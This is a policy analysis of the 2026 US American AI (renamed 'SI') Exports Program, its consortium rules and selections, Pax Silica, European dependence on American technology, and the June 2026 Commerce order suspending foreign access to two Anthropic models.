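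The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill would bring remote use of chips under export control law, while the November rule controls the chips themselves. Its effect on Europe depends largely on whether the final text covers all foreign users or only those connected to countries such as China. If it covers all foreign users, BIS could require licenses from European companies that rent chips in Virginia, though BIS would first have to write a rule.

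Sponsors often attach such measures to the annual defense bill because Congress almost always passes it. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported in August that AI and competition with China featured prominently in both the House and Senate proposals. On December 3, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A condition in that law would be harder to remove than the diffusion rule because a new administration could not stop it with a press release and would need Congress to repeal it.

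## How the full-stack export program works

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI systems American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers. The same day, BIS, the Commerce agency that decides on export licenses, put on public display its rule restricting remote access to chips. The International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that helps American companies sell abroad, runs the export program.

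Each group offers a full-stack package, which combines chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. The government selects the packages, recommends them to foreign governments and companies, and gives the sellers some help with licenses and financing, but it doesn't buy or sell the packages itself.

### From the executive order to 78 applications

The program began on July 23, 2025, ten weeks after BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule. That day the White House published its AI Action Plan. *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025), a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes it as a plan to speed up innovation, build AI infrastructure at home and lead abroad through exports. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the plan called on the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on secure packages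 for American allies. Trump gave Commerce the task the same day in Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack".

The order's aims, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop, include having American AI technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide". Trump also wanted other countries to depend less on AI from American adversaries. The Biden administration had tried to protect the American lead by limiting how much computing power most countries could buy, while the Trump administration expected to strengthen it by selling them more.

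Commerce had 90 days to set up the program, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and announced it on the 90th day, October 21, 2025. At first the department mostly sought comments from industry, and on November 17 it extended the comment period at companies' request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, praised the White House for consulting industry first, but PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that some of the intended beneficiaries were not pleased.

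ITA planned to promote the packages through its own commercial officers abroad and the State Department's ambassadors and foreign service officers. The interagency Economic Diplomacy Action Group would support approved packages in suitable deals. MeriTalk also reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thought the program might grow to include a trusted network of foreign technology companies.

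On March 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would soon accept proposals. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the agency's head, William Kimmitt, argued that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, under rules set out in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that has a complete package to offer and needs no buyer when it applies. Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

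### Why "AI" became "SI"

The companies applied to the American AI Exports Program, but Commerce announced its choices under the name American SI Exports Program. In between, on September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the federal government's preferred terms for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Three days later, ITA updated its web page on the National AI Center, the office that receives the proposals. The page is now titled *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026).

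Trump explained the term "super intelligence" by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Trump's order to use the new term gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), a deadline that would have fallen on November 28.

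The new name can mislead foreign buyers, because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Commerce wrote its call for proposals almost six months before the renaming, and the call set no minimum capability for the models. A package may consist of ordinary business software with AI features.

### What a package must contain

A proposal must cover five layers of technology, even if a buyer later takes only some of them. Commerce said it would interpret the layers broadly, so that companies could offer systems they were able to install. The nationality tests differ from layer to layer:

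| Layer | Examples | Nationality test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51 percent US content by value, as a presumption |
| Data | Data pipelines and labeling systems | No member from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 percent American, with an alternative for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No member from a country of concern |
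| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms, banks or ministries | No member from a country of concern |

According to Pillsbury, the countries of concern are Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Commerce excludes companies with their legal seat or main place of business in one of these countries. It also excludes companies elsewhere in which one of these countries, its companies, or its nationals hold a majority of the votes or shares.

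For each layer, the company that provides the largest share by value must belong to the consortium, so a software company can't apply with only a list of hardware it hopes to buy. But one member can cover several layers, and Commerce set no minimum number of members, so a large company could in principle form a consortium by itself.

One company, the anchor member, leads each consortium and submits its proposal. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience selling abroad. American subsidiaries of foreign companies can't be anchors, but they can be ordinary members. Companies may join several consortia and play a different role in each.

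### Measuring the hardware share

US content means value that comes from manufacturing in the United States. It includes American inputs, assembly and services connected with the manufacturing. An American brand on a server is not enough. Suppose a consortium offers $100 million worth of hardware:

- Chips worth $60 million with 40 percent US content: $24 million
- Servers and networking equipment worth $25 million with 70 percent: $17.5 million
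- Storage and cooling worth $15 million with 80 percent: $12 million
- Total US content: $53.5 million, or 53.5 percent

This package meets the test even though most of the value of its chips comes from abroad. If the chips had only 30 percent US content, the total would be $47.5 million, and the consortium would fall short. It could make up the difference by using servers with more American parts or having more of the equipment assembled in the United States.

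Because Taiwan makes so many of the leading AI chips, whether a consortium passes could depend on the definition of manufacturing services. Commerce doesn't explain in the call whether the cost of designing a chip in California counts when a Taiwanese factory produces it.

Commerce is also inconsistent about packages below 51 percent. Under one passage of the call, the hardware test is mandatory unless officials make an exception for a foreign national champion. Under a later passage, a package below 51 percent is "not automatically disqualified", though reasonable efforts to reach that share do not guarantee selection. Commerce may also ask a consortium to adjust its hardware. Pillsbury told clients that a proposal must demonstrate the 51 percent share, which is the safer assumption for an applicant.

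The call bars Chinese-owned members, subcontractors and local partners, but it also requires disclosure of hardware from such companies, which suggests that some Chinese parts further down the supply chain may be acceptable. Pillsbury advised applicants to check for these parts because Chinese companies have a significant share of the world's hardware supply chain.

### Who may own the model

The company that owns the rights to an AI model must be at least 51 percent owned and controlled by Americans. An AI lab in San Francisco would fail this test if Japanese and Gulf investors together held half of its shares.

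The rule against ownership from countries of concern also seems stricter for models than for other software. A 10 percent Chinese stake in a data-labeling company would not disqualify it, because Commerce excludes such companies only for majority ownership. For model owners, the call refers to ownership or control through "a voting or ownership interest", without the word "majority". A developer with a small Chinese shareholder would therefore want Commerce to clarify the rule before joining a consortium.

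An open-weight model can also qualify without a majority-American developer if an American-owned company handles its deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. For example, a Texas company could build its package around an open model from a Canadian laboratory and do this work itself. However, Commerce excludes open-weight models developed by companies from countries of concern, such as China, no matter who runs them.

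American developers can download a Chinese open model, train it further and publish the result under a new name. Commerce doesn't explain in the call whether it would treat the new model as American or Chinese. Excluding it would fit the program's aim of reducing dependence on adversaries' AI, but the ownership test is based on who developed and owns the model and doesn't mention what it was built from.

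### Foreign national champions

In exceptional cases, a foreign company may be the largest hardware supplier or provide the AI models. Commerce calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. It is exempt from the 51 percent tests for hardware and model ownership, but not from the bar on companies from countries of concern.

A national champion can supply the main model only in a package for its own country. A Japanese developer could do so in a package for Japan, but to make the same offer in South Korea, the consortium would need an American-owned model or an open one that an American company supports. A French company's home market would be France, not the whole EU.

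Applicants must request the exemption, name the foreign company and explain how its participation serves the American national interest. The Commerce Secretary decides after consulting the departments of State, Energy and War (formerly Defense) and the White House science office. A foreign government might accept an American package more readily if a local company supplied a visible part of it. American companies would probably still provide the rest, so the exemption could help them make a sale they would lose with a fully American package.

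The term "national champion" has caused some confusion. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, mentioned reports that Washington would name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "AI national champions". In the export program, the term refers to foreign companies, and those three don't need that designation to take part.

### How Commerce selects packages

A proposal must explain who would build, own and run the system, how the consortium would protect it, and which parts might need an export license. The applicants also list the federal help they want. They have to name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify the foreign competition there. Letters from interested buyers are optional.

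Commerce first checks whether the proposal is complete. The call allows 14 business days for this in one passage and 14 days in another. Officials then consult the other departments and decide whether the package serves the national interest. They consider compliance with the program's rules, the goals of Executive Order 14320, national security risks and cybersecurity. They don't score or rank proposals, and can weigh these factors differently for each package and market.

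Commerce can also select any number of packages, so applicants don't have to compete for a single place. Commerce promises in the call to designate any proposal found to be in the national interest, but that promise would be hard to enforce, since officials decide what the national interest is and the call does not oblige the government to choose anyone.

This discretion lets officials accept a package with too little American hardware if, for example, it could displace a Chinese supplier in an important market. But applicants can't tell in advance how much weight officials will give such an argument. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* list some reasons for rejection, such as failing the ownership tests or a criminal investigation or indictment over export controls that involves people associated with a member. Rejected applicants may resubmit with a short explanation of what they have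 changed.

The Commerce Department intended to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete. Under that schedule, a proposal filed on the last day would have received a decision by about September 20, unless officials had asked for more information. The department announced its first selections eight weeks after that date.

### What selection brings

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page advertises government advocacy, prioritized export licensing and "priority access to federal financing". Under the more cautious terms of the call, a selected consortium will receive "one or more" of the listed benefits when American officials find this to be in the US interest. A consortium might therefore appear on the government's public menu of packages and get little else.

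Advocacy may be the most useful benefit in countries where the government is the main buyer. American officials can introduce a consortium to a foreign ministry, invite it to official events and speak for it when it bids for a contract. Pillsbury thinks Commerce's Advocacy Center, which already supports American bidders abroad, could play an important part. However, Commerce reserves the right to support another selected consortium, or an American company outside the program, so a consortium can't count on the embassy's support when others want to sell to the same ministry.

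Licensing priority moves an application forward in the queue but doesn't change the standard for approving it. It helps most with sales to countries such as Saudi Arabia, where advanced chips need a license, and helps little with ordinary sales to EU buyers, which don't need one. If many of the largest exporters have priority, each benefits less, and companies outside the program may wait longer unless BIS adds staff.

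Financing comes through agencies other than Commerce. On May 21, 2026, the Export-Import Bank, a government lender that supports American exports, launched an initiative called ExportAI to help finance the packages Commerce selects. Pillsbury also suggests that applicants consider support from the Development Finance Corporation and other agencies. Support could include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and money for feasibility studies.

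Commerce only refers a consortium to these lenders, and each lender applies its own rules on risk, so a selected package may still fail to get a loan. Commerce also doesn't guarantee a license or a foreign buyer. If a country needs a license for the American chips in a package, a ministry that chooses the package from the menu has no assurance that the chips will arrive.

### The 33 consortia

Commerce's November list has 33 consortia but only 19 anchor companies, because several companies lead more than one group. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), a news agency report, names Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the anchors. The 33 consortia are 42 percent of the applications. The final success rate may differ, since Commerce presented them as a first group and rejected applicants can try again.

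Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is another anchor. Its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, which uses infrastructure in the United States. Informatica's software manages the data, and the Agentforce platform runs AI agents on Salesforce's xGen models or other companies' models. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan.

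The package shows how broadly Commerce interprets "full-stack". Under the call, cloud services count as hardware, so Salesforce can cover the hardware layer with one. A foreign ministry that buys such a package may get software and computing power without owning any chips.

American commercial officers abroad can now present the packages to foreign governments and companies. In the first weeks after the announcement, the program had produced a list of approved sellers, but IANS reported no signed sales. It noted that selection gives a group access to government support, not an export contract. It also named no target countries, although every applicant had to propose at least one.

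One week after naming them, the administration made a more definite commitment to a single country, Qatar. According to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), the department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there. The deal includes security requirements and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

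Commerce did not present the Qatar deal as part of the export program. The deal shows that a government can negotiate directly with Washington for a stated number of chips, which no consortium in the program can promise. The comparison is limited because Qatar needs permission for these chips and most European buyers do not.

### Proposals for a single deal

On November 30, 2026, a second way into the program opened, for what Commerce calls on-demand consortia. Companies form these groups in response to a particular opportunity abroad, and each group needs to supply only the layers that deal requires. If a hospital network already has a data center and wants only an AI model, cybersecurity and diagnostic software, the group can leave out the hardware.

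In one respect this suits buyers better than the original menu, because few governments start with nothing, and a country that has just paid for its own data center has no reason to buy another as part of a package. It also gives smaller companies a better chance, because they don't have to organize five layers of technology before finding a customer.

The buyer may give up some simplicity in return. A full package has one anchor company that coordinates all the suppliers, whereas a ministry that combines an on-demand offer with its existing equipment has to make sure the two work together. It may also have to show that that equipment is secure, since Commerce considers cybersecurity and the end user when it decides which exports to support.

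### Would companies have made these sales anyway?

The main criticism of the program came before Commerce had selected anyone. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the administration should treat the program as economic statecraft, using trade and finance to pursue foreign policy goals. They warned against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

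With such a change, officials would focus on countries where American support could determine whether an American or a Chinese supplier gets the sale. A company that already had a willing buyer, a bank loan and no licensing problem would get little or no help, however large the sale.

The size of a contract is a poor measure of what the program achieves. Suppose a consortium signs a $200 million contract with a ministry that would have spent $180 million with the same companies anyway. The program has added $20 million in exports. If a public loan lets a US company win a $50 million contract that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese one, the program has added $50 million, even though the contract is a quarter of the size.

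Several of the program's rules support the criticism. Anchor members must have experience selling abroad, which favors established exporters such as Salesforce and Microsoft. Applicants must explain how their package serves the national interest, but they don't have to show that they need government help. Commerce can also select any number of packages, so it never has to choose between one that would change a buyer's decision and one the buyer would have chosen anyway.

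In Commerce's April statement, quoted by the International Trade Administration, Kimmitt described the program as a coordinated national effort that would support American jobs and help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". The case for coordination is reasonable in principle, because a coordinated offer can matter if a foreign government would otherwise have to assemble chips, models and security from many suppliers, or if a rival government offers a complete system with a loan.

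The call includes part of what the critics want. Commerce says a proposal will generally be stronger if the target market has demand and if American engagement could influence a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But this is only a preference, and the department may select packages for any foreign market, including one where American companies already dominate and no Chinese supplier is likely to win.

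The on-demand route could improve matters or make them worse, depending on whether Commerce asks for evidence that a sale needs its support. Officials can ask what is blocking a specific sale, such as a missing loan or a slow license, and offer only the help needed to fix it. But companies can also bring in deals they have nearly completed, hoping for cheaper financing.

A count of signed contracts won't show how much the government contributed to the sales. ITA's press releases from the fall of 2025 advertised record contracts won abroad and $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia. These are totals, not estimates of the government's contribution. To estimate that contribution for the AI packages, Commerce would need to know how far each sale had progressed when it selected the consortium. It may not know this for many packages, because its call for proposals made evidence of buyer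 interest optional.

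## What Europe gains and risks in the US export program and Pax Silica

Most European buyers can already order American AI chips without a license, so the American AI Exports Program offers them less than it offers buyers elsewhere who need one. Europe could still gain from coordinated packages, cheaper financing and sales for European companies that join American-led groups. The State Department runs a separate initiative, Pax Silica, in which governments cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. The EU and Germany joined it in June 2026. Europe could become more dependent on the United States through purchases under the export program or government commitments under Pax Silica.

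### Two readings of the export program

*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, published in August 2026 by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin think tank, offers two explanations of the program. One is that the administration has no coherent idea of the program's purpose. Officials wanted an answer to the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models, and Commerce now seems to be looking to companies for a strategy. Commerce, the State Department and the White House science office disagree, both with each other and internally, about how to deal with other countries on AI. The program may not be needed, since American AI companies' existing sales channels abroad seem to work largely well.

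The program may instead be an aggressive instrument of trade policy. American companies would offer complete systems on good credit terms and include foreign suppliers only where they were important enough. This would make buyers more dependent on American technology and tie Europe's leading companies more closely to American supply chains. Washington could also use the program in negotiations, for example by granting access to restricted chips only to countries that also bought the other layers from American companies.

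GPPi suspects that both explanations are partly right. It thinks the July 2025 plan reflected some of the ambition in the second, while the program's execution looks more like the first. It warns European officials not to assume that the program is mainly about Europe. It expects much of the effort to go to large markets in the Global South where Chinese technology companies are already well established, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya.

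### The November selections as a test

Commerce's choice of 33 consortia somewhat supports the view that the program lacks focus. Officials had said that the 78 applications exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more, according to GPPi. The department accepted about two in five applications. It published no ranking, and its rules don't list priority countries. A government with a clear plan for beating Chinese suppliers in a few markets would probably have chosen fewer packages and said where it wanted to sell them.

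The first deals followed within a week. The program will supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia and a $1 billion data center to Brunei, according to a White House announcement reported in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026). All three countries are in Southeast Asia, which fits GPPi's expectation that Europe would not be the main target. Brunei fits less well because it is small and rich, hardly a large contested market.

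One part of the Commerce Department is restricting chip sales to countries where another part wants to sell AI, which looks like the confusion GPPi described. The clearest case is Malaysia, where the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for incoming advanced chips four days before Stan's report. Indonesia and Brazil, two of the markets GPPi expected the program to target, face the same requirement.

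But the two policies also reinforce each other. Because American companies are exempt, a Malaysian ministry can get computing power more easily from an American-owned data center than by importing its own chips. This gives the ministry a stronger reason to rent from an American company than it had a month earlier. BIS has a security reason for the exemption, since it can supervise American companies more easily than foreign ones, and nothing shows that officials designed it to help the export program.

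The contracts will be better evidence of dependence than the list of consortia. The Philippine government will depend on its suppliers much less if it can replace the model or the security software without replacing everything else. Salesforce's package offers some of this flexibility, since customers can choose another company's model, but they run it through Salesforce's own platform and cloud.

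### A package for French hospitals

GPPi's main European example is Mistral, the French AI developer. Commerce could treat it as a national champion, which would let it supply the model in a package for France although it is not American-owned. Suppose a group of French public hospitals wants a system that summarizes patient records and drafts letters. It doesn't want to send the records to an American company's servers, so it will run the system in its own data center. An American anchor company offers the following package for $100 million:

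| Layer | Supplier | $ million | What Washington could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: chips and servers | American companies | 50 | New chips, replacements and resale |
| Hardware: power and cooling | Schneider Electric | 10 | American parts |
| Data | American software company | 8 | Updates and support |
| Model | Mistral | 12 | Nothing directly, under current rules |
| Security | American software company | 7 | Updates and support |
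| Applications | French medical software company | 13 | Nothing directly, unless it uses American software |

American companies would receive $65 million and French ones $35 million. The hospitals would have a French model and French medical software but would depend on American suppliers to expand the system and protect it against new cyberattacks. If Washington stopped those supplies, the system would keep running for a while but gradually become less secure and harder to repair.

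The model is the easiest layer to keep free of American control, provided the contract gives the hospitals a copy of Mistral's weights and the right to run them on any machine. BIS no longer has a special control on closed weights, so Mistral needs no American license to hand them over. If Mistral instead provided the model through an American cloud company, the hospitals would still depend on a service that an American order could stop, even with a French supplier.

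To get the exemption for Mistral, the anchor could argue that French hospitals might otherwise reject an American package altogether. An exemption for the model would presumably leave the hardware test in place, and then it would matter where Schneider Electric made its equipment. Suppose the chips and servers had 56 percent US content:

- US content of the chips and servers: $50 million × 0.56 = $28 million
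- With cooling equipment made entirely in France: 28 ÷ 60 ≈ 47 percent
- With cooling equipment that has 70 percent US content: (28 + 7) ÷ 60 ≈ 58 percent

The package would meet the 51 percent target only if the supplier made the equipment in an American factory rather than a French one. Commerce could still accept the version with French equipment, but the anchor would have a reason to avoid the risk of rejection. An American export rule could therefore move work out of France even when a French company is the package's main attraction.

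Mistral's exemption would apply only in France. For hospitals in Brussels, the anchor could still use one of Mistral's open-weight models, but an American company would have to do the work Mistral normally charges for. The limit probably reflects Commerce's aim of spreading American AI worldwide. In France, the exemption could win American companies $65 million in sales they might otherwise lose. In Belgium, where Mistral is also a foreign supplier, an exemption would mostly help a competitor of American model developers.

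The hospitals could also do without the program. They can buy the chips without a license, hire Mistral directly and put the other layers out to tender. EU procurement law would normally require a tender for a contract of this size anyway, and a place on Commerce's menu would not exempt the American group. A French public body can usually borrow cheaply, so American export credit would be worth less to it than to a ministry in a poorer country. The remaining benefit is the convenience of having one company responsible for making the parts work together.

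Under the on-demand route, an American group could offer the hospitals only servers and security software, and the hospitals could sign their own contract with Mistral. Mistral would then be outside the consortium, so the ownership test for models should not matter.

### What European suppliers could sell

When Commerce asked for comments in late 2025, several large European companies responded favorably. GPPi found "some enthusiasm" among Nokia and Ericsson (network equipment), Schneider Electric (power and cooling systems), SAP (business software) and Siemens (industrial technology). Companies across the industry broadly supported the program, but many said their support depended on how Commerce designed it. GPPi doubted whether all of this support was sincere or would lead to actual proposals.

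The design Commerce chose suits some of these companies better than it suits Mistral. It has no American ownership test for applications, so SAP or Siemens could be the main application supplier in a package for Brazil or Kenya without an exemption. Nokia, Ericsson and Schneider Electric could supply hardware in any country as long as the whole package had enough US content. The ban on Chinese members also helps Nokia and Ericsson, whose main competitor in network equipment is Huawei.

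No European company can lead a consortium, because only American companies can be anchors. A European company could still be an ordinary member of one of the 33 groups, but no report of the November selections has identified one. IANS named only American companies in its report, which covered the anchors.

GPPi advises European governments to consider promoting strong European companies as members. Membership would benefit SAP or Siemens, which could reach new customers with American diplomatic support, but it would do less for European independence. A European software company that had built its product on a Chinese open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, would have to replace the model before joining. European members would also earn more of their income from projects that American companies lead, and might then lobby their own governments against measures that annoyed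 Washington.

European governments therefore have to decide at which layers they can accept such dependence. GPPi says that supporting suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese gives Europe more freedom, but costs more and, for now, means weaker technology. A government might reasonably accept American chips, which it can't replace soon, and still insist on a European model for hospital records.

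### What members of Pax Silica promise

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a small group of allies, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. Its members promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models, and to reduce their dependence on countries that might use it as leverage. The initiative is aimed at China, which dominates the processing of several minerals that chipmakers need.

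Europe took its larger step at a summit in Washington in late June 2026, held at the US Institute of Peace according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reported that the EU joined and that Germany, the Netherlands and Greece announced their participation. Finland and Sweden were already members. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, expected 24 member countries by the end of that week. Tao's article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in criticizing the alliance, but it took these facts from the Financial Times and Euronews.

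The European Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding. That probably helps explain why the EU and Germany joined, since they could take part in the discussions without changing any law. They also had good reasons to want a say, because European industry depends on imported minerals and chips, and under the diffusion rule Washington had judged EU countries one by one without consulting them. Europe has something to offer in return, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips.

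According to a Euronews report that Tao cites, France was among the most vocal skeptics and saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", at odds with the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology. Tao also quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University in Shanghai, who warned that Europe might have to buy more American products. The declaration the EU signed contains no purchase obligation that Washington could enforce, so Ding's warning is a prediction about American pressure.

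Membership in Pax Silica has not guaranteed access to American AI. The June order barring all foreigners from two leading models applied even to people in Britain and Japan, whose governments had joined months earlier.

So far the practical benefits are small. On August 12 the State Department announced the Pax Silica AI Assistance Project, on which it hopes to spend up to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The money would pay for a digital system that records where chips, minerals and data center equipment come from, so that customs officers in member countries can clear them faster. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it first, and the department intends to extend it to other countries if the test goes well.

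European importers of heavy equipment could save some time if the system reached them. Advanced chips usually travel by air, so faster handling in Panama won't speed up deliveries much for a data center in Frankfurt. The shipment records might be more useful than the time saved, because the Commission has little information about where chips go inside the single market, and shared records could help it answer American concerns about diversion. If American officials could read the records, they would also see Europe's purchases in detail.

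As of August, Congress had not yet approved the spending. On December 3, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) listed the Panama project and a proposed $250 million fund among the commitments whose financing and supervision were still undecided.

### The dispute over the San Francisco text

In the fall of 2026, the United States proposed to widen Pax Silica from supply chains to economic security. It wanted members to endorse a new text in San Francisco on November 15. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence", and risks to their freedom to regulate.

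Vague definitions matter even in a text that isn't legally binding. In the final version, signatories promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technologies that could give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage. One government could read this as covering only the weights of the strongest models, while another could include ordinary chips or industrial software. The United States could later use the broader reading to accuse a signatory of breaking its promise.

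The dispute over "superintelligence" also matters in practice because the US government now uses the word for all AI, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", a term it defines. If European governments signed a text on the security of superintelligence, it would be unclear whether they had made a promise about a possible future technology or about every chatbot in use today.

The concern about regulation is harder to assess. If Washington argued that disclosure would help adversaries, for example, a promise to protect technology together could put pressure on the EU not to demand information about American models. It could also affect export licenses, which EU member states issue. A general commitment to security doesn't require either outcome, but European officials had reason to want clearer wording before they signed.

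The United States went ahead, and Helberg named eight partners that had signed: South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. None is in the EU. He said Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign the following week, according to *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026), a South Korean article based on a Financial Times report. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) counted nine partners. On either count, fewer than half of the alliance's members signed at the start.

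It is unclear whether the three European countries signed. On December 3 Bureaucracy Times still listed nine partners, which suggests they had not, although the site may have repeated the figure from November. Helberg also had an interest in presenting European support as settled. If the three did sign, they accepted a text that other EU governments had not, and the member states are again divided over American technology policy, this time by their own choice.

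The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital. It sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of important technologies and infrastructure. These groups will probably have to settle what the declaration's vague terms mean in practice, so a government that stays out avoids the commitment but loses its chance to narrow it.

### Has access become conditional?

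American officials have attached, or threatened to attach, several demands to AI exports. Some are better documented than others, and only some affect Europeans who want to buy chips today.

| Demand | Evidence | Effect on EU chip buyers in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $40 billion of chips and align security rules | Joint statement, August 2025 | Political promise only |
| Drop digital taxes and rules | Trump's public threat, August 2025 | None so far |
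| Invest in American AI to get very large orders | Press reports of a draft rule | None, BIS withdrew the draft |
| Stay out of Chinese AI initiatives | Leaked State Department letter | None, concerns membership of American initiatives |
| Prevent evasion of chip controls | BIS rule, November 2026 | Possible penalties for the country |
| Buy other American layers to get chips | GPPi's scenario | No known demand |

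The demand about digital rules is the most direct threat to Europe. On August 25, 2025, four days after the EU and the United States published their joint statement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital market rules would face new tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips unless they removed these measures. He didn't name the EU, but its two main laws on online platforms fit the description.

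Trump has not carried out his threat against chip exports to Europe, and the reasons BIS gives for its current restrictions concern China and diversion, not the regulation of American companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office instead threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions over the EU's digital rules. It named SAP, Siemens and Mistral among the possible targets, so the administration was threatening companies that Commerce might welcome into its export packages. Antonia Hmaidi of MERICS had predicted that Trump would prefer tariffs to chip controls as a way to press Europe over such rules. His actions so far are consistent with that prediction, although he did threaten chip exports.

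The evidence that Europeans will have to buy American is weaker. A consortium has to meet American content and ownership tests, but a European buyer doesn't have to use a consortium. GPPi fears that Washington will sell restricted chips only to countries that also buy American models or software, but this remains speculation for Europe because most sales there aren't restricted.

Washington has more leverage over countries that need permission to buy chips. Qatari buyers can't simply order advanced chips from Nvidia, so their government had to negotiate a deal with the U.S. Department of Commerce, which in November agreed to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars. If BIS brought back a license requirement for the EU, American negotiators could ask Europeans to buy other American products in return for chips.

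The demands the administration has written into rules and diplomatic letters mostly concern China. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, described a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. In the November rule, BIS said it might restrict chip sales to countries that tolerate evasion of its controls. A European government may lose little by staying out of Chinese-led bodies, but it would find it much harder to stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap to run and which anyone can download. GPPi expects Washington to try to persuade or coerce other countries not to build on these models, as it did with Chinese equipment for 5G phone networks. The 5G campaign had mixed results in Europe, even though governments could see the equipment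 and order operators to remove it.

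## The June 2026 order that cut foreign access to two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days. The department asked nothing of foreign governments and gave them no notice. According to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, the United States had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a leading AI model.

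### Three days on the market

In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform most people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to selected organizations. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, under a program called Project Glasswing.

On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. These safeguards, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), include smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests.

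Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That was 11:21 p.m. in Paris. According to a customer's court complaint quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. A French company running Fable 5 overnight could have lost it before 1 a.m. on Saturday, with nobody in the office to switch to another model.

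The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. If a bank shared one account between New York and Frankfurt, an American in the Frankfurt office could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a French analyst in New York could not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for every customer, including Americans.

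HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company learns which customers are foreign nationals, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only them. Europeans would lose access either way, but American customers would have less reason to press for an end to the order.

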